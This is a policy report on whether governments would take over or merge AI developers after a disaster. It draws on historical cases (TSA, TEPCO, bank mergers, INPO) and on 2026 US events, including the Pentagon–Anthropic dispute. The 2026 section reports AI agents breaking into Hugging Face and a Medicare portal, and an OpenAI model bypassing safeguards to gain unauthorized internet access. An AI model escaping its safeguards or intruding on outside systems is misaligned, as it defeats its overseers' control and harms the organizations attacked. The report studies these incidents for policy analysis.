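The best comparison of private and government screeners comes from airports that chose private contractors under a program the TSA opened in 2004. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 of these airports with others in the same categories. The private screeners did better in most instances on annual recertification tests. They beat the average in about half of the instances at spotting fake weapons inserted into X-ray images, and most of the privately screened airports tested scored below average on covert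 checks of how staff instructed and dealt with passengers. GAO did not attribute these differences to the type of employer, because checkpoint layouts and kinds of travelers also vary. Three earlier studies by the TSA or its consultants generally found private screeners as good as government screeners or better, though GAO had criticized the methods of one study.

The private airports had to follow federal procedures and match federal pay and training standards, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of who employs the screeners. It gives little evidence that public employment by itself makes a dangerous activity safer. If a government took over an AI developer but kept the same researchers and methods, the takeover might also change less than its supporters expect.

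The government also withheld much of the evidence. GAO had to leave its detailed results out of the public version because the Department of Homeland Security considered them classified or sensitive. This was reasonable, because terrorists could use the figures to choose an airport, but it meant passengers could not judge whether the federal takeover had worked.

### Tokyo Electric after Fukushima

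On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay for the damage without public money. In September 2011 Japan's government created a fund to help TEPCO pay compensation. On 31 July 2012 the fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in return for 50.11% of the votes and an option to take more. An outside lawyer became chairman, but TEPCO kept most of its staff and still owned its reactors.

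Parliament replaced the nuclear regulator at about the same time. The old agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident partly on collusion between officials and TEPCO. The more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012 and imposed tougher standards on every nuclear operator, whether or not the state owned shares in it. The effect of state ownership on safety is therefore hard to separate from that of the new regulator, which probably did more.

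State ownership did not prevent further lapses. In 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest nuclear plant, and inspectors later learned that intruder-detection equipment had been out of order. The authority barred TEPCO from operating the plant in April 2021 and lifted the ban in December 2023.

The government also gained a financial interest in restarting reactors. It planned to recover part of the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, and the shares would be worth more if the company's reactors were running. Kalash fears the same conflict of interest from public stakes in AI companies, but in Japan a separate authority could still block a restart.

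### The bank mergers of 2008

American officials helped JPMorgan Chase buy a failing rival, Bear Stearns, in March 2008. After Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, mergers came faster. Regulators seized Washington Mutual on 25 September and sold its banking business to JPMorgan the same day. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, and Bank of America bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue law on 3 October, and ten days later the Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept public capital.

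The Merrill Lynch deal came closest to a forced merger. In December, Bank of America's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, considered abandoning it because Merrill's losses were growing. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson warned him that regulators could remove the bank's management if he backed out, and Lewis went ahead with the deal. Paulson later confirmed the warning to Congress.

In Britain, Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, a large mortgage lender, three days after Lehman failed. The competition authority found that the merger could substantially reduce competition. Ministers added financial stability to the legal grounds for approving a merger and cleared the deal on 31 October. The combined bank held about 30% of Britain's personal current accounts. It also took on HBOS's bad loans, and the government ended up owning 43% of the bank.

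The mergers made the largest banks even larger. Bloomberg reported in 2012, using Federal Reserve data, that the assets of the five largest American banks rose from 43% of national output before the crisis to 56% at the end of 2011. But concentration had been growing since long before the crisis. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, the five largest banks held 17% of the industry's assets in 1970 and 52% in 2010. The crisis accelerated a trend that would probably have continued without it.

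Banks did become safer in one important way. The core capital of the largest American banks, which absorbs losses before a bank fails, rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by 2015. Regulators achieved this with stress tests and new capital rules, which would also have worked on a larger number of smaller banks. The mergers stopped several immediate collapses but made each surviving bank harder for a government to let fail.

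Something similar could happen with AI. Merging two developers might stop one of them from releasing a dangerous model in a panic, but more of the country would then depend on a single organization's models and judgment, so officials might hesitate to shut it down.

### Three Mile Island, where the owners stayed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lessons never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

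President Carter appointed a commission, which reported after about six months. It sharply criticized both the plant's owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities had already begun to organize, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body through which they still send teams of experienced staff to inspect one another's plants.

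INPO cannot close a plant, but it can pressure owners in other ways. It gives each plant a confidential grade and discusses the results in front of chief executives from across the industry. An insurer owned by the utilities has charged more for plants with poor grades. If these measures fail, INPO can turn to the company's directors or the federal regulator. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that utilities cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

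Plant safety improved. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year; by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, partly because they broke down less. No other American commercial reactor has had a core melt. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the federal regulator also required better training, control rooms and emergency plans.

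The system still missed a serious problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurized water. Both INPO and federal inspectors had visited the plant while the hole was growing.

Frontier developers share one of the utilities' reasons to cooperate, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules or a takeover for all of them. But most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a neighbor take their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and a safety lesson can reveal how a model works. The basic designs of the utilities' reactors also changed slowly, while AI developers replace their best models every few months. An AI version of INPO would therefore need stronger legal backing and much faster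 inspections.

### What haste does to a new institution

A rushed government tends to fix what the public can see. After the September 11 attacks, Congress replaced airport screeners because travelers could see them at every airport, and it set a deadline that left little time for careful hiring. The cost of the TSA's main recruitment contract grew from $104 million to about $740 million in less than a year, and the agency later dismissed more than 1,200 screeners after background checks. If a government replaced an AI laboratory's staff or granted them security clearances that quickly, it could give a spy or an unreliable employee access to model weights.

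Officials acting in haste also know too little about what they are taking over. Railtrack had no proper register of the condition of its tracks, bridges and tunnels. The National Audit Office found that Network Rail, the only bidder, had bid on the assumption that running and renewal would cost about £4 billion a year. Five months after the purchase, the new managers raised the forecast to more than £6 billion. The chief executive of Lloyds later told members of Parliament that his bank had examined HBOS far less thoroughly than it normally would.

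Ignorance made it harder to impose conditions on public support. A public body promised to cover whatever Network Rail spent above its allowance in 2003–04, which the regulator put at roughly £3 billion. The National Audit Office thought the government should have considered releasing the support in stages. The transport department replied that conditions would have frightened lenders, and that the court needed to know the company would not run out of money again. Both arguments would come up after an AI disaster. Officials might want proof that a laboratory was safe before paying for its next training run, and its managers might warn that any interruption would drive away staff or let a rival get ahead.

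More time doesn't guarantee a better design. Britain spent years planning the privatization that Kemp blames for Hatfield. Delay can also do harm, for example if officials waited for a six-month inquiry to finish before stopping an AI system that was still attacking hospitals. The better lesson from Three Mile Island is that governments can make urgent decisions separately from permanent ones. Regulators kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985, but the country did not have to decide within weeks who should own nuclear power. After an AI disaster, a government could halt dangerous training runs at once and leave decisions about mergers and ownership until investigators knew what had happened.

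### How long emergency control lasts

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises ratchet up the size of government. In a war or depression, the public demands action and officials take on new powers. Some of these powers end when the danger passes, but government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, courts uphold them, and voters get used to them.

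Testing this argument requires an estimate of what government spending would have been without the crisis. Suppose the government spends 10% of national income before a crisis, 30% at its height and 15% ten years later. If spending would have reached 12% without the crisis, the ratchet accounts for three of the five percentage points of growth, and if it would have reached 15% anyway, there was no ratchet.

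American railroads in the First World War fit the thesis well. The federal government took control of them at the end of 1917 and gave them back to their private owners in March 1920, but the law that returned them also gave regulators more power over rates, mergers and new lines.

Randall Holcombe tested the thesis in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993) and found little support for it in the spending figures. Higgs can answer that spending is a poor measure, because a government can command people without spending much. That reply is fair and especially relevant to AI, where a veto over training runs would require almost no spending. But it also makes the thesis harder to test, because there is no agreed way to count powers, and almost every crisis leaves behind some law that a supporter could call a ratchet.

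Network Rail at first seems to be a case where state control only increases. It became a public body of the transport department on 1 September 2014, and McLoughlin (2014), in *Transport infrastructure*, said that as transport secretary he would appoint its future chairs. The state has since taken over more of the railway. Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025), in an update from October 2026, lists six train operators that have moved into public ownership under a recent law, with two more expected within six months. The Department for Transport's *Better journeys ahead* (2026) says a new body, Great British Railways, will run both track and trains once it is set up in 2027.

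But Hatfield does not explain all of this. The 2014 change followed a revision of European accounting rules, and the recent transfers followed a manifesto promise by the party that won the 2024 election, long after the emergency had ended. Higgs would probably answer that the takeover had made public ownership seem normal. He might be right, but political opinion could also have changed for other reasons.

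The TSA resisted giving up control more directly. In January 2011 its head refused to let more airports switch to private screeners unless there was a "clear and substantial advantage". Congress changed the approval standard in February 2012, and GAO reports that the TSA then approved every new application it received. A legislature can make a takeover easier to reverse if it keeps paying attention, though most American airports still use federal screeners.

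Governments have been much better at giving back shares. The US Treasury sold its last ordinary shares in Citigroup in December 2010, about two years after the rescue. Britain sold its last shares in Lloyds in 2017 and in NatWest, formerly the Royal Bank of Scotland, in 2025. Shares have a market price and buyers, and selling them raises money for the treasury. None of this is true of a government agency, nor would it be true of a secret AI project. Even a company with shares can stay under government control for a long time. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government took over in September 2008, were still under its control in 2025.

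Officials could keep a copy of an AI company's model weights, so returning the company to private owners on schedule would not undo a takeover. A legal limit on what officials may do with the models would offer more protection than a deadline for selling the shares.

### Why these cases may mislead

Estimating how likely a takeover is requires also looking at disasters that did not lead to one. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. India did not nationalize the plant's operator, an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It took charge of the victims' legal claims and settled them for $470 million. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government paused deepwater drilling and reorganized the regulator, but it did not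 take over BP, which owned most of the well.

BP even stayed responsible for plugging the well. When reporters asked why the government did not push the company aside, Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the response, asked what he would replace it with. BP and its contractors had the equipment and the engineers. A government facing an AI system that had escaped human control might similarly depend on the developer, at least during the first weeks.

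A shortage of money explains many of the takeovers better than the death toll does. The Hatfield crash killed four people, far fewer than Bhopal, but Railtrack was running out of cash and trains still had to run. The transport secretary told Parliament that the company would be £700 million short by 8 December (Hansard, 2001). TEPCO and the rescued banks also needed public money. Airport screening is the exception. Congress acted because it no longer trusted the contractors or the airlines that hired them.

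A disaster at a frontier developer worth more than a trillion dollars might therefore lead to a takeover only if investors fled or damages claims exceeded its assets. Insolvency would also remove much of the owners' power to resist, whereas a rich developer could pay victims, hire lawyers and offer concessions, as BP did. But an AI attack on American soil could lead to a takeover even of a solvent developer, because it would alarm Congress much as the September 11 hijackings did.

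None of these industries was racing a foreign rival for a decisive military advantage. Britain could run its trains slowly for months, and the main harm was delays to passengers. American utilities could improve their plants without fearing that China would build a better reactor first and threaten them with it. After an AI disaster, some officials would want to slow down for safety, while others would see a takeover as a way to beat China. The earlier cases provide very little evidence about which group would win.

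Broken rails and reactor shutdowns happen often enough to count, and engineers can learn from each one. But an AI system that no one can correct might cause no visible failures before a catastrophic one. A government project could therefore report fewer security breaches and harmful outputs every year, as Network Rail reported fewer broken rails, without anyone knowing whether existential risk had fallen.

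## How the US government responded to AI alarms and incidents in 2026

In 2026, the US government came closest to compelling a frontier developer when the armed forces wanted to use its models on terms set by the military. When AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, officials relied mostly on investigations and voluntary promises. All of these events were much less severe than the kind of disaster this report considers as a trigger for a government takeover or merger.

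### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic was a trusted military supplier before the Pentagon acted against it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two prohibitions that became known as the company's red lines. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

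In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining a new military AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

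When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

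Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense.

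Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the ban, and the Treasury, the State Department and others followed within a week. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

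Hegseth's remark about other vendors may explain why he excluded Anthropic and never used the Defense Production Act. A government with several suppliers can punish one and buy from the rest. If a merger had left the country with a single advanced developer, excluding it would have deprived the armed forces of their best models, and compelling it to cooperate would have looked much more attractive. Consolidation could therefore make later coercion more likely.

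### The lawsuits over the supply-chain label

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had based the label on two laws. One is section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from their contracts.

On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, Judge Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors and the section 3252 label. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA label. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtained AI "during an active military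 conflict". The government would have an even stronger argument against such interference after an AI disaster.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

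The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA label on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority did not require hostile intent because the law covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority considered it sufficient that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the Pentagon can do with it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she believed FASCSA also requires malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

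The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence. The law firm Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that his company had no objection to the operation. Lin also thought officials were retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the majority thought they were responding to its refusal to accept a contract term.

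As a result, the Pentagon can still tell its contractors to remove Claude from their defense work, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

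Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military systems keeping control over lawful uses of its product, since commanders need to know that the system will work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an opposing brief from 17 former officials of both parties, who warn that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

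These positions can be reconciled. Lin's judgment allows the Pentagon to refuse to buy a product with conditions attached, but not to punish the seller by trying to ruin its other business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more worrying for developers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may turn a law aimed at compromised suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

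The dispute bears on power concentration because mass surveillance and weapons that fight without soldiers would both let a small group hold power with the cooperation of fewer people. Anthropic's refusal was a weak check on this, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If the government had controlled every developer, no supplier could have refused. Congress could write the same limits into law, which would be more democratic than leaving them to a chief executive, but it had not done so by early December.

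### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June, an alarm about Claude Fable 5, then a new Anthropic model, led the government to direct a temporary restriction on access to it. This was the closest the government came to blocking a release that year. The same month, Trump's order on AI innovation and security rejected licensing, which would have created a general system for restricting models.

As the Cairo Review essay notes, the episode never made clear which body had the final say. Unclear authority can help a government in a small emergency, because a company that depends on official goodwill may comply with a request without asking for its legal basis. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. The same ambiguity could be dangerous in a larger emergency, when several agencies might give conflicting instructions or a developer might spend days in court while its model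 did more harm. Congress could prevent this by putting one agency in charge, stating what evidence it needs and giving the developer a quick appeal.

Restricting access also deals with only part of the danger. It reduces misuse by keeping a model away from terrorists and criminals, but the developer can still run the model on its own computers, where it might write code, help train its successor or try to escape. A government worried about loss of control would need authority over what happens inside the company, including training runs.

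### Agents that broke into outside systems

The summer break-ins were closer to loss of control than anything in the Pentagon dispute. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Outside investigators later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In a separate incident, AI agents broke into a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans.

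Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several frontier developers, though Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Investigators can demand documents and embarrass executives, and may eventually bring a case, but they can't order a developer to stop a training run at short notice.

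OpenAI itself took the strongest known measure. In September, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it paused the training and evaluation of most of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

That pause can support either side of the argument about state control. A private company stopped expensive work without a government order, which suggests that private control need not be reckless. But it stopped after repeated failures, and it alone would decide when to start again. A less cautious company, or one closer to bankruptcy, might have carried on.

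### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors to check them, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), they agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will then judge whether they have kept to the agreement.

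Trump called the Accord morally binding and praised self-regulation. The Accord has no legal force, and the companies hire their own auditors. The public promises may still have some effect, because journalists, investors and opponents in court can cite a specific promise that a company has broken. Nobody could test this by early December because the first deadlines had not passed.

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. According to iDNES.cz, its task is to coordinate federal work to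 keep the United States' lead in superintelligence. Its 120-day deadline falls around the end of January 2027. Representatives of the developers met government officials in early December to discuss next steps.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's group. Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the memorandum on 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the task force's members, who include representatives of the FBI and the department's national security and antitrust divisions. They will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse advanced AI. One official said the department would also press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

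These bodies are set up mainly to protect American AI from rivals and criminals, and no published document gives either one the power to stop a training run. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's instruction to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, and argues that its development must not slow down.

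These arrangements could still matter after a disaster. A president who wanted to act within hours would already have an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, prosecutors with an overview of AI cases and a list of people to call at each company. He would not have to wait for a new agency, like the one Congress created for airport screening. But officials who spend their careers countering foreign spies would probably treat an AI accident as a security problem, and might respond with more secrecy even where outside scientists could help find the cause.

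In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were necessary. On 25 September, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The channel could help after an accident that looked like an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

### The appeals of 30 November

Two months after the Accord, the heads of the two leading developers said more had to be done. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary promises. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of his essay, describes five rules he wants Congress to pass. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would carry out compulsory tests. Developers would have to assess the risks of training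 models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. They would also have to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Amodei's other two rules concern speed. One is the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help develop its successor. The other would let the government block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused.

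Anthropic has adopted milder versions of some of these ideas. It delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

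Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, about a sixth to a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Such a gap is to be expected when companies are racing. Amodei described even six weeks as a very substantial delay, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, but it would not lose ground to other American developers if they all had to wait as long.

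Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they want limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, because a system far beyond human understanding may be impossible to control even if its designers have given it the right aims. They proposed a series of thresholds, each requiring safeguards before a system may cross it. They also asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take time over safety do not lose out to faster competitors. Unlike Amodei's proposal, which would apply to the next training run, theirs concerns the most distant and extreme systems.

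Both companies' proposals would keep several private developers and give the state more power over each of them. Neither company asked for public ownership or a merger. Both could benefit commercially. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a reason to examine how the rules would affect small firms, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented, since Anthropic is paying for its own delay.

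Congress had passed none of Amodei's five rules by early December. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. But the AI measures lawmakers were trying to add to the year-end defense bill were export restrictions, including closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Amodei supports these too, because he thinks a bigger lead over China would give American developers time to be careful. Trump instead uses the Chinese threat to argue for lighter rules.

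### When the government used compulsion

| Event | Government response | Did it bind the company? | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute, from February | Threatened DPA order, federal ban, supply-chain label | Yes, until a court blocked part of it | Military access |
| Fable 5, June | Directed a temporary restriction | In practice, though its authority was unclear | Alarm about the model |
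| Break-ins by agents, from July | Inquiries, the Accord, new coordinating bodies | Only through the inquiries | Public safety and security |
| Appeals for limits, 30 November | No new safety law by early December | No | Loss of control |

The US government acted most harshly against Anthropic, which had not broken into anything. The Pentagon penalized it for keeping two restrictions, while OpenAI, whose agents had attacked another company, faced inquiries and signed a voluntary agreement. If this pattern continued after a disaster, a takeover might aim first at securing AI for the armed forces. Such a takeover could raise the risks of power concentration and war without doing much to prevent loss of control.

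The Fable 5 restriction is an exception, because an alarm about a model led to a real constraint. The difference in treatment also has causes other than motive. A president can use a single post to tell agencies to stop buying a product, and existing laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but no law clearly lets officials stop a dangerous training run. OpenAI paused its own work, so the government had less need to force a pause. Politics played a part too, since Trump attacked Anthropic as a "radical left" company, and a different president might have treated it more gently.

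Even in Anthropic's case, officials excluded the company but seized nothing. Exclusion reduces a developer's revenue without restricting what it builds. That may be enough for a customer that wants better terms, but it would be useless against a company whose models threatened the public. After a disaster, the government would have to choose between leaving such a company alone and controlling it directly.

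### Why mass casualties could change the response

A few calm responses are weak evidence about the probability of a takeover. If each of three incidents had the same independent chance, *p*, of leading to one, the chance of no takeover would be (1 − *p*)³. Even if *p* were 63%, there would be no takeover about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. So three incidents without a takeover can't rule out a high probability even for incidents of the same size, and a disaster that killed thousands would be far larger.

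The government's response to small incidents may not predict its response to a disaster. In August 2001, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the government would never take over airport screening. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, and in 1997 a White House commission had recommended that the government certify the companies that screened passengers. Regulators still had not finished the necessary rule when the September 11 attacks happened. Ten weeks later, Congress replaced the companies with federal screeners.

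If an AI disaster killed people, victims' families would demand an explanation, and legislators would find it hard to defend a committee of auditors as a sufficient answer. Trump would also find it politically harder to keep dismissing the wider danger, though he might blame one company or a foreign enemy and keep his general policy. The response would also depend on the cause. If terrorists had used a stolen model, officials would probably tighten security and hunt the thieves. If a developer's own agents had caused the deaths and kept spreading, officials would have a much stronger reason to send people into the company.

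The voluntary commitments of 2026 could raise or lower the chance that the government takes over or merges AI developers after a disaster. If the auditors find problems early and companies fix them, Congress may conclude that private developers can be trusted even after an accident elsewhere. But if a company that signed the Accord caused the disaster, its promises would count against it and the other signatories, and officials could say they had tried self-regulation and it had failed.

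## Polls, forecasts and demands for public ownership

Most Americans want the government to do more to control AI, and many like the idea of the public owning part of the companies that make it. But pollsters do not appear to have asked whether the government should take over AI developers after a disaster. The closest questions are about public shareholdings and government power to block dangerous models.

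### What Americans tell pollsters

The strongest support for public ownership comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. Among the half who read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", 69% supported the idea. Support was 64% among the other half, who read the same question with Senator Bernie Sanders named as the sponsor. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample and about four points for each half, so the difference could be due to chance.

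Much of this support is lukewarm. In the version without Sanders's name, 21% strongly supported the transfer and 48% somewhat supported it. The question didn't mention any costs, and it had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side.

The same poll suggests how much a "not sure" option can matter. Verasight found that 81% favored giving the federal government authority to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". A separate question, about who should have the final say in safety disputes, included a "not sure" option. On that question, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

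Americans are much less supportive of state ownership as a general principle. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reports a poll of voters from August 2025, the month the US government took its stake in Intel. That poll asked about private companies in general, so the two polls don't show that opinion changed within a year. People may prefer a fund that belongs to "the American public" to a company that belongs to the government, even if officials would run both.

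Several other polls found that people wanted more regulation but didn't agree much on who should be in charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 51% of 1,002 registered voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 54% said the same of the tech industry.

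Support for government control also depends on who runs the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February survey, Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Many people who want the government to control AI might therefore oppose a takeover that put him in charge of it.

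### Plans to share the wealth

Sanders published his plan at the start of June 2026. The largest American AI companies would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would hold it for the public. Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* reports his estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth far less, so the plan presumably covers much larger technology companies too.

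Sanders's main argument is about fairness. In a passage quoted by a Reuters columnist, he says AI companies built their models from books, songs, computer code and conversations produced over many generations. He thinks the public has therefore earned a share of the profits, and he wants the money to help the workers hurt most by automation. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, likewise connects support for his plan with layoffs and rising spending on AI.

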